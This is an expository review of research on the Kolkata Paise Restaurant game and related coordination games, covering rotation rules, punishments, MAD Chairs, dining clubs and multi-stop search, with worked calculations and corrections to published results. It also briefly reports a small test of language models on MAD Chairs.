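Ghosh and colleagues tested a rule that weights each restaurant by its position counted from the bottom. With 1,000 restaurants, the best has a weight of 1,000 and the worst has a weight of 1. The weights add up to about N²/2, so a restaurant that lies a fraction x of the way up the ranking gets 2x visitors on average and stands empty with probability e^(−2x). Averaging over all restaurants gives the utilisation:

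f = ∫₀¹ (1 − e^(−2x)) dx = (1 + e^(−2))/2 = 0.57

Ghosh and colleagues report 0.58. Their calculation pairs the best restaurant with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and assumes that any pair with customers has exactly two. The integral doesn't need this approximation when N is large, so a simulation should give 0.57.

The top tenth of restaurants have a customer on 85% of evenings, and the bottom tenth on only 9%. A stronger preference for quality leaves more restaurants empty, and f falls to 0.50 if agents use the squares of these weights.

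Feeding fewer agents can still yield more total value if most of the wasted meals are poor ones. When the values of the meals are evenly spaced, choosing by quality yields more than random choice only if the best meal is worth more than about 2.8 times the worst.

Ghosh and colleagues also let agents switch between choosing at random and choosing by quality. An agent switched after going hungry for a set number of evenings in a row. The split between the two methods settled at the same level whatever the starting mix, unless the set number was N or more. Agents who choose by quality meet larger crowds, so they go hungry and switch slightly more often. If agents switch after one hungry evening, about 47% of a large population will be choosing by quality at any time.

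### The agent at the bottom

Suppose agents A, B, C and D are at the four restaurants with meals worth 8, 7, 6 and 5 respectively. As before, D gains nothing by joining A for one evening. Sharma, Anamika and colleagues (2017) note in *The Saga of KPR* that agents at low-ranked restaurants still have a reason to try for better ones. The strength of that reason depends on what A does after losing a draw.

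If everyone follows win-stay, lose-shift, D should challenge A. D gives up 1 on average that evening. If D wins the draw, D returns to the best restaurant from then on, and A, who went hungry, moves to the only vacancy, D's old restaurant. If D loses, D can go back to that restaurant. D then gains an average of 1.5 an evening, so the next evening alone more than makes up for the initial loss. C has a weaker reason to do the same. The rule that settles fastest when meals are equal is therefore unstable when they differ.

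A can prevent this by returning to the best restaurant even after losing a draw. D then averages 4 by challenging A and 5 by staying away, so D stays away. The arrangement is now stable, but A gets 8 every evening and D gets 5, whereas each would average 6.5 if they took turns.

### The fair rule

Ghosh and colleagues propose two rules that could start a rotation without a planner. Under the one they call fair, agents do the following:

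1. On the first evening, each agent goes anywhere.
2. An agent who ate at rank k goes to rank k − 1 the next evening. An agent who ate at rank 1 goes to rank N.
3. An agent who went hungry returns to the same restaurant.

This reverses win-stay, lose-shift, since agents move after a success and stay after a failure. With the four agents from the earlier example, where A and B both start at the best restaurant, it takes three evenings.

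| Evening | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Agents fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A eats, B does not | C | Nobody | D | 3 |
| 2 | C eats, B does not | Nobody | D | A | 3 |
| 3 | B | D | A | C | 4 |

Ghosh and colleagues state without proof that the rule settles within N evenings. We can prove it by picturing N carriages moving in a loop past the N restaurants, each going up one rank every evening and from rank 1 back to rank N. An agent who eats stays in the same carriage. An agent who goes hungry stays at the restaurant and boards the next carriage to arrive.

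1. If a carriage has any passengers, one of them eats and stays in it. An occupied carriage therefore never becomes empty.
2. If n agents share a carriage, n − 1 of them go hungry and board the carriage behind. Each of these failures passes back one carriage every evening, although the agent who bears it may change, because a newcomer can win the draw against the earlier passenger.
3. When failures reach an empty carriage, one of them ends, because one of the agents boarding it eats.
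4. Suppose a failure has still not ended on evening N. It has then been in N different carriages, and all of them are occupied. But N agents in N occupied carriages must be one to a carriage, so nobody is hungry, which is a contradiction.

The limit of N evenings can't be lowered, because if all agents start at one restaurant, one more of them eats each evening and the last waits until evening N. Counting the possible starts gives a probability of (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) that a random start also takes all N evenings. This is 1/2 for two agents, 4/9 for three and about 37% for a large number.

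Most restaurants fill much sooner. A carriage is still empty on evening t if, for every s up to t, it and the s − 1 carriages ahead of it started with fewer than s agents in total. The ballot theorem, a classical result about random walks, gives the probability of this in a large game as t^t e^(−t)/t!, or about 0.4/√t. On the tenth evening, 87% of restaurants have a customer, the same as under the greedy crowd-avoiding rule. A rule that needs about N evenings to reach a perfect rotation can therefore still feed most agents soon. Ghosh and colleagues consider such rules useless when N is very large, which is true if the aim is a perfect rotation.

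To follow the fair rule, an agent needs to know only whether it ate and which restaurant comes next in the order. The order does not have to reflect quality, as long as all agents use the same one.

Its weakness is that it recovers slowly from mistakes. If one agent in a settled rotation goes to the wrong restaurant, the agent who loses the draw there moves back one place in the rotation and collides with the agent already in that place. The collisions continue until a losing agent reaches the place that the first agent left. On average, this takes N/2 evenings, and one agent goes hungry on each of them, so with a thousand agents, one mistake leads to about 500 missed meals.

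### The asymptotically fair rule

Under the fair rule, an agent who has just eaten at the best restaurant must go to the worst. Under the asymptotically fair rule of Ghosh and colleagues, that agent stays at the best restaurant, an agent who ate anywhere else moves up one rank, and an agent who went hungry goes to the worst.

With three agents, the result is a cycle of three evenings. In the table, A wins the draw on the second evening and C wins it on the third.

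| Evening | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Agents fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | 3 |
| 2 | A and B | C | Nobody | 2 |
| 3 | A and C | Nobody | B | 2 |
| 4 | C | B | A | 3 |

One restaurant is empty on two evenings out of three, so f averages 7/9, or 0.78. The same pattern holds for any N. One agent holds the best restaurant while the other N − 1 climb towards it through a loop of N positions, which leaves one gap. When the gap is at the top, nobody challenges the holder and everybody eats. On the other N − 1 evenings of the cycle, two agents compete for the best restaurant and one other restaurant is empty. The average waste is (N − 1)/N², or about 1/N when N is large.

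Getting there is very slow. After a random start with 1,000 agents, about 368 go hungry on the first evening, and the rule sends all of them to the worst restaurant on the second. That restaurant feeds one of them each evening, so only about one vacancy fills every three evenings.

| Evening, with 1,000 agents | f, fair rule | f, asymptotically fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
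| 100 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |

For most of the first thousand evenings, then, far fewer agents eat under the rule that is easier to accept, and many of those who go hungry have chosen the same low-ranked restaurant.

### Whether agents stay in a rotation

Assume again that the best meal, b, is worth less than twice the worst, w. Under the fair rule, an agent who refuses to leave the best restaurant meets the agent arriving from rank 2. Whoever loses the draw stays and meets the next arrival. The agent who refused therefore needs two evenings on average to get one meal there. Since b is less than 2w, it would have done better with two meals anywhere else.

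An agent does better by jumping the queue. Suppose 1,000 meals have evenly spaced values from 5 to 8. An agent who has just eaten the best one faces about 500 evenings of below-average meals. If it goes to rank 500 instead, it wins a place there after one hungry evening on average, then climbs through 500 evenings of above-average meals. It loses an average meal, worth 6.5, on the hungry evening and gains about 375 from the jump. It can do this every round.

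In small groups, the fair rule prevents this without punishment. With the same range of values and agents who care equally about all future evenings, agents do not benefit from jumping the queue if there are 16 or fewer restaurants. In larger groups, the gain from skipping the poor restaurants outweighs the loss from going hungry for one evening.

Agents can avoid the problem by rotating on a fixed schedule. Each agent has a set starting place and moves up one rank every evening, whether or not it ate. An agent who goes to a better restaurant out of turn may win one meal but never takes over another agent's place, because the other agent keeps to its own schedule. The deviating agent could gain only on that evening, and b < 2w rules that out. Each evening's arrangement is efficient and is also a Nash equilibrium of the one-evening game. Agents have no reason to deviate from a sequence of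 such equilibria that doesn't depend on past play, so the schedule needs no punishments, and a slip leads to one lost meal instead of 500.

The agents still have to agree on their starting places. If they can see the previous evening's crowd at every restaurant, they can use win-stay, lose-shift until each restaurant has one agent, which takes about a week for a thousand agents. They all start rotating the next evening. If each agent saw only its own restaurant, they would have no common signal to start.

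### What punishments have to do

A schedule of turns is not enough by itself if the best meal is worth more than twice the worst. Suppose the four meals are worth 8, 7, 6 and 3. The agent whose turn it is to have the meal worth 3 can join the agent at the best restaurant and expect 4. To keep the rotation going, the others need a threat they would be willing to carry out.

One such threat is for the others to end the rotation and play a pure equilibrium of the one-evening game forever, with the offender as one of the two agents who compete for the best meal. The offender then has an expected payoff of 4 every evening. The threat is credible because no agent could do better by departing from this arrangement.

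The agent then has to compare 4 every evening, starting tonight, with the rotation of 3, 6, 7, 8 and so on. Let δ be the value of a meal tomorrow relative to the same meal today. The rotation is at least as good if

(3 + 6δ + 7δ² + 8δ³)/(1 + δ + δ² + δ³) ≥ 4

which holds when δ is at least about 0.30. So even quite impatient agents comply. The order of the rotation matters too. If the best meal comes straight after the worst, as in 3, 8, 6, 7, the threshold falls to about 0.22. In a long rotation in rank order, an agent at the bottom faces many poor meals before any good one, so mixing the order matters more as N grows.

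To carry out the punishment, the others must know who broke the rotation. With a calendar, they can work this out from crowd sizes alone, because the offender's assigned restaurant will be empty. The drawback is that innocent agents also have to compete for the best meal every evening, and a single mistake ends the rotation for everybody. Ghosh and colleagues mention punishment only briefly, but recommend such schemes for small groups.

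The agents must also decide who gets the best place first. For two players, *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* analyses a strategy called "turn taking with independent randomizations", which gets the players into a rotation and settles who has the good turn first. In the restaurant game, two agents who toss coins to choose between two restaurants take two evenings on average to choose different ones, and can alternate from then on. With many agents, a perfect split by chance would take far too long, so they need a learning rule first.

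### Agents who never move

Even when all the meals are equally good, an agent can do better by ignoring a learning rule. An agent who always goes to the same restaurant eats slightly more often than those who follow the crowd-avoiding rule.

But staying put is better only when most others move. When nearly everybody else stays put, 37% of restaurants are permanently vacant. An agent who searches at random finds one of these in less than three evenings on average, and then eats there every evening. Selfish agents would probably end up as a mixture of those who stay and those who move. When restaurants are ranked, an agent at a good one has more reason to stay, because it has more to lose by leaving.

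### How people play

Ghosh and colleagues say the fair rule needs experiments before anyone argues for or against it. They think a person who looks far enough ahead might accept the worst meal after the best, as a tacit commitment that keeps the rotation going.

Sharma and colleagues ran a Kolkata game with people who had a financial incentive to do well, but report only preliminary findings. Neither experience nor extra information about earlier rounds significantly raised utilisation. The players fell into three broad types:

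- Some changed restaurants very often, in reaction to what had just happened. Sharma and colleagues call them noise traders.
- Some made the same choice in every round.
- The rest changed a few times.

Players who had just gone from failure to success were significantly less likely to change. This resembles the "win-stay" half of win-stay, lose-shift and is the opposite of what the fair rule requires.

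The first two types alone could explain why experience did not help. If some people pick a restaurant at random and keep it, while the others pick at random every evening, the crowds have the same distribution as under random choice. So f is about 0.63 in a large game, whatever the share of each type. Sharma and colleagues don't report the utilisation or the number of players, so we can't check whether their groups did better than this. They say their results differ somewhat from earlier simulations.

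They also describe older experiments on coordination games in which some equilibria are better for everyone than others. In one, groups of 14 to 16 people first aimed for the best equilibrium but settled for the safest one within a few rounds. In another, groups stayed close to whichever equilibrium they started near. Players in those games wanted to make matching choices, so the results may not carry over to restaurants. If they do, a group that begins with a fixed order may well keep it, even though every member would gain from taking turns if none knew which place they would get.

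### Caste and turn-taking with too few chairs

Santos-Lang and Homan compare a fixed order with turn-taking in MAD Chairs, a repeated all-fail game they construct by adding players to a coordination game until there are more players than chairs. *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly* compares MAD Chairs with the lifeboat problem, a one-round model by Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock in which players choose between lifeboats and those in an overcrowded one lose. MAD Chairs is the repeated version with one seat in each boat.

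Both strategies rank the chairs by how often players have chosen them, and rank the players by debt. A player who wins while another loses takes on a debt to the loser equal to the loser's estimated chance of winning that round. Beating a strong player therefore creates a larger debt than beating a weak one.

Under the caste strategy, the player with the most debt takes the least popular chair, the next most indebted takes the second least popular, and so on. The players left over all go to the most popular chair and lose. Under turn-taking, the player with the least debt takes the most popular chair, and the most indebted players collide at the least popular one.

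Santos-Lang and Homan illustrate this with five players and four chairs, A to D, after three rounds in which each win paid $10.

| Player | Won so far | Next move, caste | Next move, turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | B, wins | B, loses |
| 3 | $20 | D, wins | B, loses |
| 1 | $10 | C, wins | D, wins |
| 2 | $0 | A, loses | C, wins |
| 4 | $0 | A, loses | A, wins |

Three players win each round under either caste or turn-taking, which is the most possible with five players and four chairs. Under caste, players 5, 3 and 1 win every round. If the same people always play, each keeps the chair it had before, as A did when it kept returning to the best restaurant. With turn-taking, debts shift after each round, and each player wins 60% of the time in the long run.

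Santos-Lang and Homan try to prove that turn-taking would replace caste. They show that the lowest-ranked caste player would do better if everyone took turns than if nobody changed strategy. From this they conclude that all caste players would switch to turn-taking if those were the only two strategies.

The conclusion depends on the proof's strong assumption that when the lowest-ranked player converts, every other player who is not yet taking turns converts too. That includes the players at the top, who win every round under caste and would win only 60% if they took turns. The paper also argues that in a population of caste players, no player gains by being the only one to depart from caste, because the losers would still lose and the winners would give up a win. The proof shows why those at the bottom would want everyone to change, but not why those at the top would agree.

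### Ganging up on one player

Another strategy that competes with turn-taking is what Santos-Lang and Homan call gaslighting. Some players take turns with one another but exclude the others. A member whose turn it is to lose deliberately takes the chair reserved for an excluded player, so both lose. The excluded player keeps losing and starts to look unable to learn the rules, and the rest of the group may then stop repaying that player's favours.

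With n players and m chairs, each member of a group of m gaslighters wins at a rate of (2m − n)/m, while turn-taking gives every player a rate of (m − 1)/n. These rates are 1/2 and 1/3 for three players and two chairs, and 3/4 and 3/5 for five players and four chairs. The gaslighters win more often than they would by taking turns whenever (n − m)² is less than m. With 100 chairs, this holds for any number of players from 101 to 109.

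Santos-Lang and Homan argue that turn-taking still beats gaslighting, but their comparison uses a rate of m/n for turn-taking, which is possible only if players can sit out a round. All but one of the players due to collide at the last chair then stay away, so every chair has a winner. Turn-taking wins in that version of the game because m/n is always greater than (2m − n)/m when n and m differ. Gaslighting can win in the version where players can't sit out, which is also the version with the 60% figure.

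An excluded player can retaliate by taking the chair meant for the weakest gaslighter, which gives that gaslighter a reason to change sides. Gaslighters can prevent this by privately reassigning their chairs before every round so the excluded player cannot tell whose chair is whose.

The Kolkata game with λ = 1 has a place for everybody, so agents can rotate without anyone missing a meal. Under the one-served rule, an agent who blocks another still has an even chance of eating. The results for MAD Chairs are therefore most relevant where agents outnumber places and collisions harm everyone involved.

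### Testing programs

Santos-Lang and Homan propose the game as a test for AI systems. They argue that an AI able to control scarce resources would be playing a high-stakes version of the same game, so it should first show that it can master a harmless one. They tested five language models on the example with five players and four buttons: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, GPT-4o mini, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-V3. Each model had to recommend a button for every player in each round, assuming that the players could communicate and wanted to win as much as possible in the long run.

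They judged that all five failed:

- GPT-4o mini and QwQ did not produce the maximum of three winners in every round.
- Claude arrived at the caste strategy.
- Gemini proposed a schedule by which players rotate off the losing chair one at a time.
- DeepSeek could not justify its arrangement convincingly enough to persuade selfish players to follow it.

Gemini's answer deserves more credit than it got, because in a fixed group such a schedule can give every player the same 60% as turn-taking by debt. Santos-Lang and Homan object that someone has to choose the schedule and adjust it when players join or leave, and that players could exploit it by entering or leaving at the right moment. These problems arise in open groups, but the prompt described five players and an indefinite number of rounds.

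The test was small and used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. One model also chose the moves for all five players, so the test measured whether a model can design and defend an arrangement, but not whether several models, each playing for itself, would follow it.

Tournaments between separate programs would test this more directly. Santos-Lang and Homan proposed them in 2025, along with public leaderboards where AI systems could look up the best known strategy for sharing a scarce resource. They report that some listeners at the conference where their paper was presented were uneasy about a world in which everyone could look up the winning move in any social situation, as chess cheats do with a computer.

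Santos-Lang has since released open-source software that lets people, AI systems and fixed strategies play both MAD Chairs and the Kolkata game, and reports that turn-taking ranks first. One measure behind this ranking compares the worst-off players on each side when two strategies meet in equal numbers. On that measure, turn-taking does better than caste, and caste does better than the other strategies. The measure leaves out how well the best-off players do.

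There is less evidence from people. Santos-Lang and Homan expect human players to drift towards caste, then switch to turn-taking once the screen shows the move each strategy recommends. *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly* reports that people have already played the version with five players and four buttons, but gives no results.

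## Dining clubs: coordination within a group

The rotations described so far need every agent to take part. Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin (2023), in *Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem*, study the case where only some agents coordinate and all restaurants are equally good. The coordinating agents form a dining club and divide restaurants among themselves every evening, so no two members collide. Everyone else chooses at random, so members can still collide with outsiders.

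### What members and outsiders can expect

Let a share c of a very large population belong to the club, and let m = 1 − c be the share outside it. The number of outsiders at any one restaurant, K, then follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. The two chances of eating follow from it:

1. A member who meets K outsiders eats with probability 1/(K + 1). The average of this is e^(−m) Σ mᵏ/(k!(k + 1)), and since k!(k + 1) = (k + 1)!, the sum is (e^m − 1)/m. A member therefore eats with probability A = (1 − e^(−m))/m.
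2. An outsider meets just as many other outsiders, but with probability c there is also a club member at the restaurant. If there is no member, the outsider's chance is A too.
3. If there is a member, the outsider's chance is 1/(K + 2), which averages B = (e^(−m) − c)/m².
4. The outsider's overall chance is therefore (1 − c)A + cB, which is less than the member's by c(A − B).

With half the population in the club, A = (1 − 0.607)/0.5 = 0.787 and B = (0.607 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.426. Members eat on 79% of evenings and outsiders on 61%. The overall rate is 70%, compared with 63% when there is no club. Counting empty restaurants gives the same total. A restaurant is empty only if the club sends nobody there and no outsider comes, so f = 1 − me^(−m) = 0.697.

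| Share in the club | Members who eat | Outsiders who eat | All agents who eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 63% | 63% |
| 10% | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| 25% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| 50% | 79% | 61% | 70% |
| 75% | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 53% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | – | 100% |

Outsiders eat less often as the club grows, but the decline is slow. The last outsider would find a member at the same restaurant every evening and eat half the time. Members gain from every recruit, so they have no reason to keep anyone out.

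Clubs in other games can be exclusive. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulate 15 vehicles that all take the faster of two routes, where no driver gains by switching alone. If three self-driving cars switch together, all three arrive sooner because an adaptive traffic light responds to them. The drivers who stay arrive later, and total travel time rises. Two more cars could each gain by following the three, but if both do, one of them is no better off. The dining club also leaves outsiders worse off, but its members gain more than the outsiders lose.

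### Why the club grows

Harlalka and colleagues let agents choose whether to belong. They use the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average. Here that gives

dc/dt = c(1 − c) × (member's chance − outsider's chance) = c²(1 − c)(A − B)

The right-hand side is positive whenever c is between 0 and 1, so any club that starts will grow. This makes a population with no club unstable. A universal club is stable because anyone who leaves it drops to a 50% chance of being served.

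The replicator equation comes from biology, but imitation also leads to it. Suppose each agent compares its latest result with that of a random other agent, and copies a more successful agent with a probability proportional to the difference. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that this produces the replicator equation when the population is infinite. In the restaurant game, an agent who went hungry and meets one who ate would join that agent's club, or go without a club if that agent had none.

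If each agent makes one such comparison every evening, time in the equation is measured in evenings. The c² makes growth very slow at first, because members' only advantage is that they avoid one another, and a small club has few members to avoid. The club takes about 340 evenings to grow from 1% of the population to 10%, about 35 more to reach half, and about another two weeks to reach 99%.

Real populations are finite, so a small club may not last that long. In a population of 1,000, a club of ten gains an average of one member about every 38 evenings, while chance moves two or three agents in and out of it every evening. By a rough calculation, such a club dies out about three times in four. Neither paper on dining clubs explains how a club gets started, but this estimate suggests that it needs a sizeable group of founders.

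### The food tax

Members still go hungry when they lose a draw to an outsider. Harlalka and colleagues therefore let the club take a fraction κ of each meal that a member gets and share it equally among the members who went hungry. If members eat with probability p, the pot holds pκ meals per member, and a fraction 1 − p of the members draw on it, so each of them receives pκ/(1 − p). Members who ate keep 1 − κ. The two amounts are equal when

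κ = 1 − p

With half the population in the club, the rate is 21%, and each member gets 79% of a meal every evening instead of a whole meal on 79% of evenings. As the club grows, fewer members go hungry and the rate falls.

The tax works like insurance. It doesn't change the average meal, so it doesn't change how fast the club grows, and agents who care only about the average gain nothing from it. Real labourers would probably prefer four-fifths of a lunch every day to a full lunch four days in five and none on the other.

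### Freeloading and collapse

Now suppose that outsiders who went hungry can pose as hungry members and take a share of the pot. Take 1,000 agents, half of them in the club, and let every hungry outsider cheat:

- Of the 500 members, about 393 eat and pay 21% of their meals into the pot, which then holds about 84 meals.
- The 107 hungry members and 197 hungry outsiders divide this, and each gets 0.28 of a meal.
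- Members now average 0.68 of a meal and outsiders 0.72.

The club survives only if it starts above a critical share of the population. Below that share, outsiders do better, so members leave. As the club shrinks, its members' advantage falls and its tax rate rises, so more leave until none remain. Harlalka and colleagues put the critical share at about 57.7% when every hungry outsider cheats, and their equations also give it for lower rates of cheating.

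| Hungry outsiders who cheat | Share the club needs to survive |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 58% |

Even rare cheating puts a small club at risk, but a club that includes almost everyone can withstand any amount. A cheat then averages only three-quarters of a meal, while members get a full one. If cheating spreads slowly enough that the club always stays above the critical share, everyone still ends up joining.

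A lower tax limits the losses from cheating, because outsiders take an amount proportional to what members pay in. Halving the tax from the equalising rate lowers the critical share from 58% to about 34% when every hungry outsider cheats. With no tax, outsiders have nothing to take and the club always grows. A young club might therefore do best not to insure its members until it is large.

Harlalka and colleagues also let cheating spread by the same replicator rule, with members, cheats and honest outsiders as three groups. Cheats do at least as well as honest outsiders, so the latter die out, and for a while the club and the cheats can both grow. Depending on the starting shares, either everybody eventually joins the club or only cheats are left, who then have no pot to take from and get only the 63% of random choice. If there are no honest outsiders at the start, the dividing line is again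 at about 58% members.

### Several clubs

Suppose two clubs cover the whole population and the first has a share c₁. One of its members meets a member of the other club with probability 1 − c₁ and then eats half the time, so its chance of eating is (1 + c₁)/2. If the clubs are equal, every member has a 75% chance, while a 60–40 split gives members of the larger club 80% and the others 70%. Agents therefore move to the larger club, which makes it more attractive, until everyone belongs to it. Only an exactly equal split persists, and any disturbance upsets it. *Evolutionary Stability of Multiple Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem*, by Griffin, Harlalka and Belmonte, likewise reports that a system with several clubs tends towards a single one.

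Clubs can choose the same restaurants, just as individual agents can, which lowers utilisation. If k equal clubs include the whole population, they fill the same share of restaurants as k agents choosing at random among k restaurants, which is 70% for three clubs and 65% for ten.

Harlalka and Griffin add loyalty to this picture. Their agents tolerate some inequality, and switch groups only if the other group's chance of eating is higher by more than a threshold, here called the tolerance. With two clubs, no outsiders and an infinite population, the difference between the chances is c₁ − ½. A club therefore attracts members only if its share is at least ½ plus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a 60–40 split tips over into a single club, but a 55–45 split lasts for ever. (The paper describes a club below the upper limit as shrinking, but by its own equation a club shrinks only if its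 share is at most ½ minus the tolerance. In between, nobody moves.)

### Why small populations behave differently

By these equations, two equal clubs should stay equal at any tolerance above zero. Harlalka and Griffin simulated 100 and 200 agents, starting with two equal clubs, and found that one club usually took over anyway if the tolerance was below about 0.185.

In the simulations, agents do not know the true chances of eating. They go out for 100 evenings and then meet in random pairs. If one agent ate on a smaller share of evenings than the other, by more than the tolerance, it joins the other's club. A run ends when one club contains every agent or after 100 rounds. Agents in clubs of equal size all have a 75% chance of eating, but over 100 evenings the difference between two agents' shares has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Some agents therefore switch because of bad luck, the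 clubs become unequal, and from then on the larger club does offer a better chance of eating. A tolerance of 0.185 is about three standard deviations, so luck alone rarely produces a difference that large.

The figure of 0.185 depends on the length of the records. In Harlalka and Griffin's formula for the chance of a switch between equal clubs, tolerance appears only multiplied by the square root of the number of evenings, so with records of 400 evenings, half the tolerance would give the same chance. Their formula for the chance that one club takes over also contains a fitted exponent, 337 for 100 agents and 35,113 for 200. With the first exponent, a takeover has an even chance at a tolerance of about 0.19, as in the simulations, but with the second that tolerance rises to 0.26, so the formula is a poor guide to other population sizes.

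Sharing food reduces the effect of luck. If both clubs pool all their meals, every member has the club's average record, and the two clubs remain separate at much lower tolerances, as the equations predict. If only one club shares, it has a slight advantage at tolerances between 0.12 and 0.14. Harlalka and Griffin repeated this experiment with 100 runs per setting to rule out chance, but they don't explain the advantage, partly because they treat luck as symmetric, which it isn't when agents have a 75% chance of eating. A member of the other club is about three times as likely to fall 13 points short of the average as to exceed it by 13. Unlucky agents who leave for the sharing club should therefore outnumber the lucky ones who draw its members away. This probably explains at least part of the advantage, although the advantage did not appear in a test with only four agents.

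Freeloading does more damage here than in the single-club model. When 2.5% of the other club's hungry members took a share, the sharing club lost more often than it won at low tolerances, and at 5% the effect was stronger. Two equal clubs offer the same 75%, so losing even a little food to freeloaders makes one of them worse. The printed procedure divides the food among the club's members and all the hungry members of the other club, whether or not they cheat, which would take a fifth of the sharing club's food at any rate of cheating. Anyone repeating the experiment should divide the food only among those who claim it.

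### What it costs to run a club

In all these models, a club places its members perfectly, without effort or expense. The simulations give each member a different restaurant, drawn at random. In practice, a club needs an organiser, as central assignment does, and the organiser has to reassign places when members join or leave.

Harlalka and colleagues come closest to including this cost in a simulation with two clubs and some outsiders, where the clubs charge 5% to 15% of each meal for upkeep and return none of it. At higher fees, more of the starting positions ended with no club. By the formulas above, membership in a single club is worth a 5% fee only if the club includes at least about 12% of the population, and a 15% fee only if it includes at least about a third.

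If the restaurants are equal, a club could keep coordination simple by assigning each recruit a permanent restaurant, which takes one message. If the restaurants are ranked, members will want turns at the good ones, so the club has to keep a timetable.

Members could also find their places without an organiser. Cigler and Faltings note that schemes for sharing radio channels can get close to full use, but that the messages they need offset part of the gain. In their own method, agents learn separate places by trial and error. With 64 agents, learning took longest when there were exactly as many channels as agents, and a club likewise has one place to give out per member. Newcomers were too aggressive if they tried for every slot, but not aggressive enough if they held back in proportion to the number already present.

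The outsiders in these models never learn, which makes the club look better than it would among agents with memories. If members kept the same restaurants, outsiders who noticed would start to avoid those restaurants, and both members and outsiders would eat more often. When outsiders choose at random, a club must enrol about 74% of the population to match the 80% utilisation of the crowd-avoiding rule, which needs no organisation.

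## Vehicle hire and searching nearby after a refusal

In the models so far, anyone turned away from a restaurant, including a club member who loses the draw to an outsider, goes hungry because there is no time for a second attempt. This assumption is reasonable for a labourer with a short lunch break, but not for most other settings where people might apply the game. A taxi driver who finds no passenger at the station can drive on to the next street, and a patient who finds one hospital full can try another.

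### Agents who try again

In the version with limited queues described earlier, agents arrive one after another and move on from any queue that is full. Chakrabarti and colleagues found a utilisation of 1 when the limit, q*, was one agent and 0.68 when it was two.

A short calculation gives the same numbers. Suppose K agents would join a restaurant's queue if it had no limit, where K follows a Poisson distribution with mean u. With q* = 2, the queue length is the smaller of K and 2, which averages 2 − (2 + u)e^(−u). Every agent ends up in some queue, so the average must be 1, which requires u = 1.146. The fraction of restaurants with no customer is then e^(−1.146) = 0.318, so f = 0.68. The same method gives 0.641 for q* = 3 and 0.634 for q* = 4.

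With a limit of one customer per restaurant, everybody eats only because agents keep searching until they find a free restaurant. If a thousand agents search a thousand restaurants at random without trying the same one twice, each visits 6.5 restaurants on average, and the last to arrive visits about 500. Real agents may have time to visit only two or three.

Suppose instead that all agents make their first choice at the same time, and that those who aren't served then pick another restaurant at random, without knowing which restaurants still have a meal.

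1. After the first attempt, 36.8% of agents are hungry and 36.8% of restaurants still have their meal.
2. The hungry agents spread over all N restaurants, so a given restaurant gets none of them with probability e^(−0.368) = 0.692. The fraction of restaurants that still have a meal falls to 0.368 × 0.692 = 0.255, and f rises to 0.745.
3. A third attempt leaves 0.255 × e^(−0.255) = 0.197, so f = 0.803.

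The calculation is the same as for the rule under which agents who ate return to the same restaurant and all hungry agents search all restaurants the next evening. A second attempt during one lunch break therefore feeds as many agents as a second evening under that rule, and agents need no memory. Each further attempt adds less, with f reaching 0.838 on the fourth and passing 0.90 on the eighth.

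Hungry agents find a meal much more often if they can see which restaurants still have one. Each attempt then works like an evening of win-stay, lose-shift, and utilisation is 0.865 after two attempts and 0.950 after three.

### Tours of nearby restaurants

Kastampolidou, Papalitsas and Andronikos (2021), in *DKPRG or how to succeed in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant game*, built a version of the game around extra attempts. They point out that the original game makes three unstated assumptions:

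- All agents start from the same place.
- Every restaurant is close enough to reach and return from during the lunch break.
- The restaurants are too far apart for anyone to try a second.

Together, these put the agents at the centre with the restaurants roughly in a circle around them, an unlikely layout for a city. Kastampolidou and colleagues instead scatter the restaurants at random across the city, so the distance between neighbouring restaurants shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 1,000 restaurants in 100 square kilometres, a restaurant's nearest neighbour is about 160 metres away on average, so an agent who has reached one restaurant can usually try another.

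Each agent follows the same procedure:

1. The agent gives every trip between two restaurants a cost that combines the distance with the agent's own tastes.
2. The agent plans a cheap round trip through all the restaurants. Finding the cheapest is the travelling salesman problem, which takes far too long to solve exactly for many restaurants, so the agent uses a fast approximate method.
3. At lunchtime the agent goes to the first restaurant on the tour, then to the second if the first has no meal for them, and so on for up to m stops.
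4. The next day, an agent who ate goes straight back to the restaurant where that happened. An agent who went hungry plans a new tour of the restaurants that nobody visited.

For a large number of agents, Kastampolidou and colleagues derive an expected utilisation on day t of

f = 1 − e^(−tm)

The fraction of agents who get a place on the first day is 0.865 with two stops and 0.950 with three. In the tabulated results for two stops, all one million agents have a place by the eighth day.

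The formula's values are too high because it counts visits that never take place. The proof treats a restaurant as vacant only if it is not among the first m stops on anyone's tour. But an agent who eats at the first stop never goes to the second, so a restaurant that appears only as the second stop of such agents stays vacant. With tours fixed in advance, the correct first-day values are 0.745 and 0.803, the same as for the blind search. The published values would be right if hungry agents could see the remaining vacancies and replan before every stop.

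| Day | One attempt a day | Two stops | Three stops | Two stops, published formula | Three stops, published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.745 | 0.803 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

The column for one attempt a day shows win-stay, lose-shift, which is also step 4 of the procedure. Both need a public list of yesterday's vacancies. The extra stops produce the gain on the first day, and after that they speed up a process that would reach f = 1 without them. For a million agents, two stops cut the time until everyone eats from about 14 days to 10 or 11.

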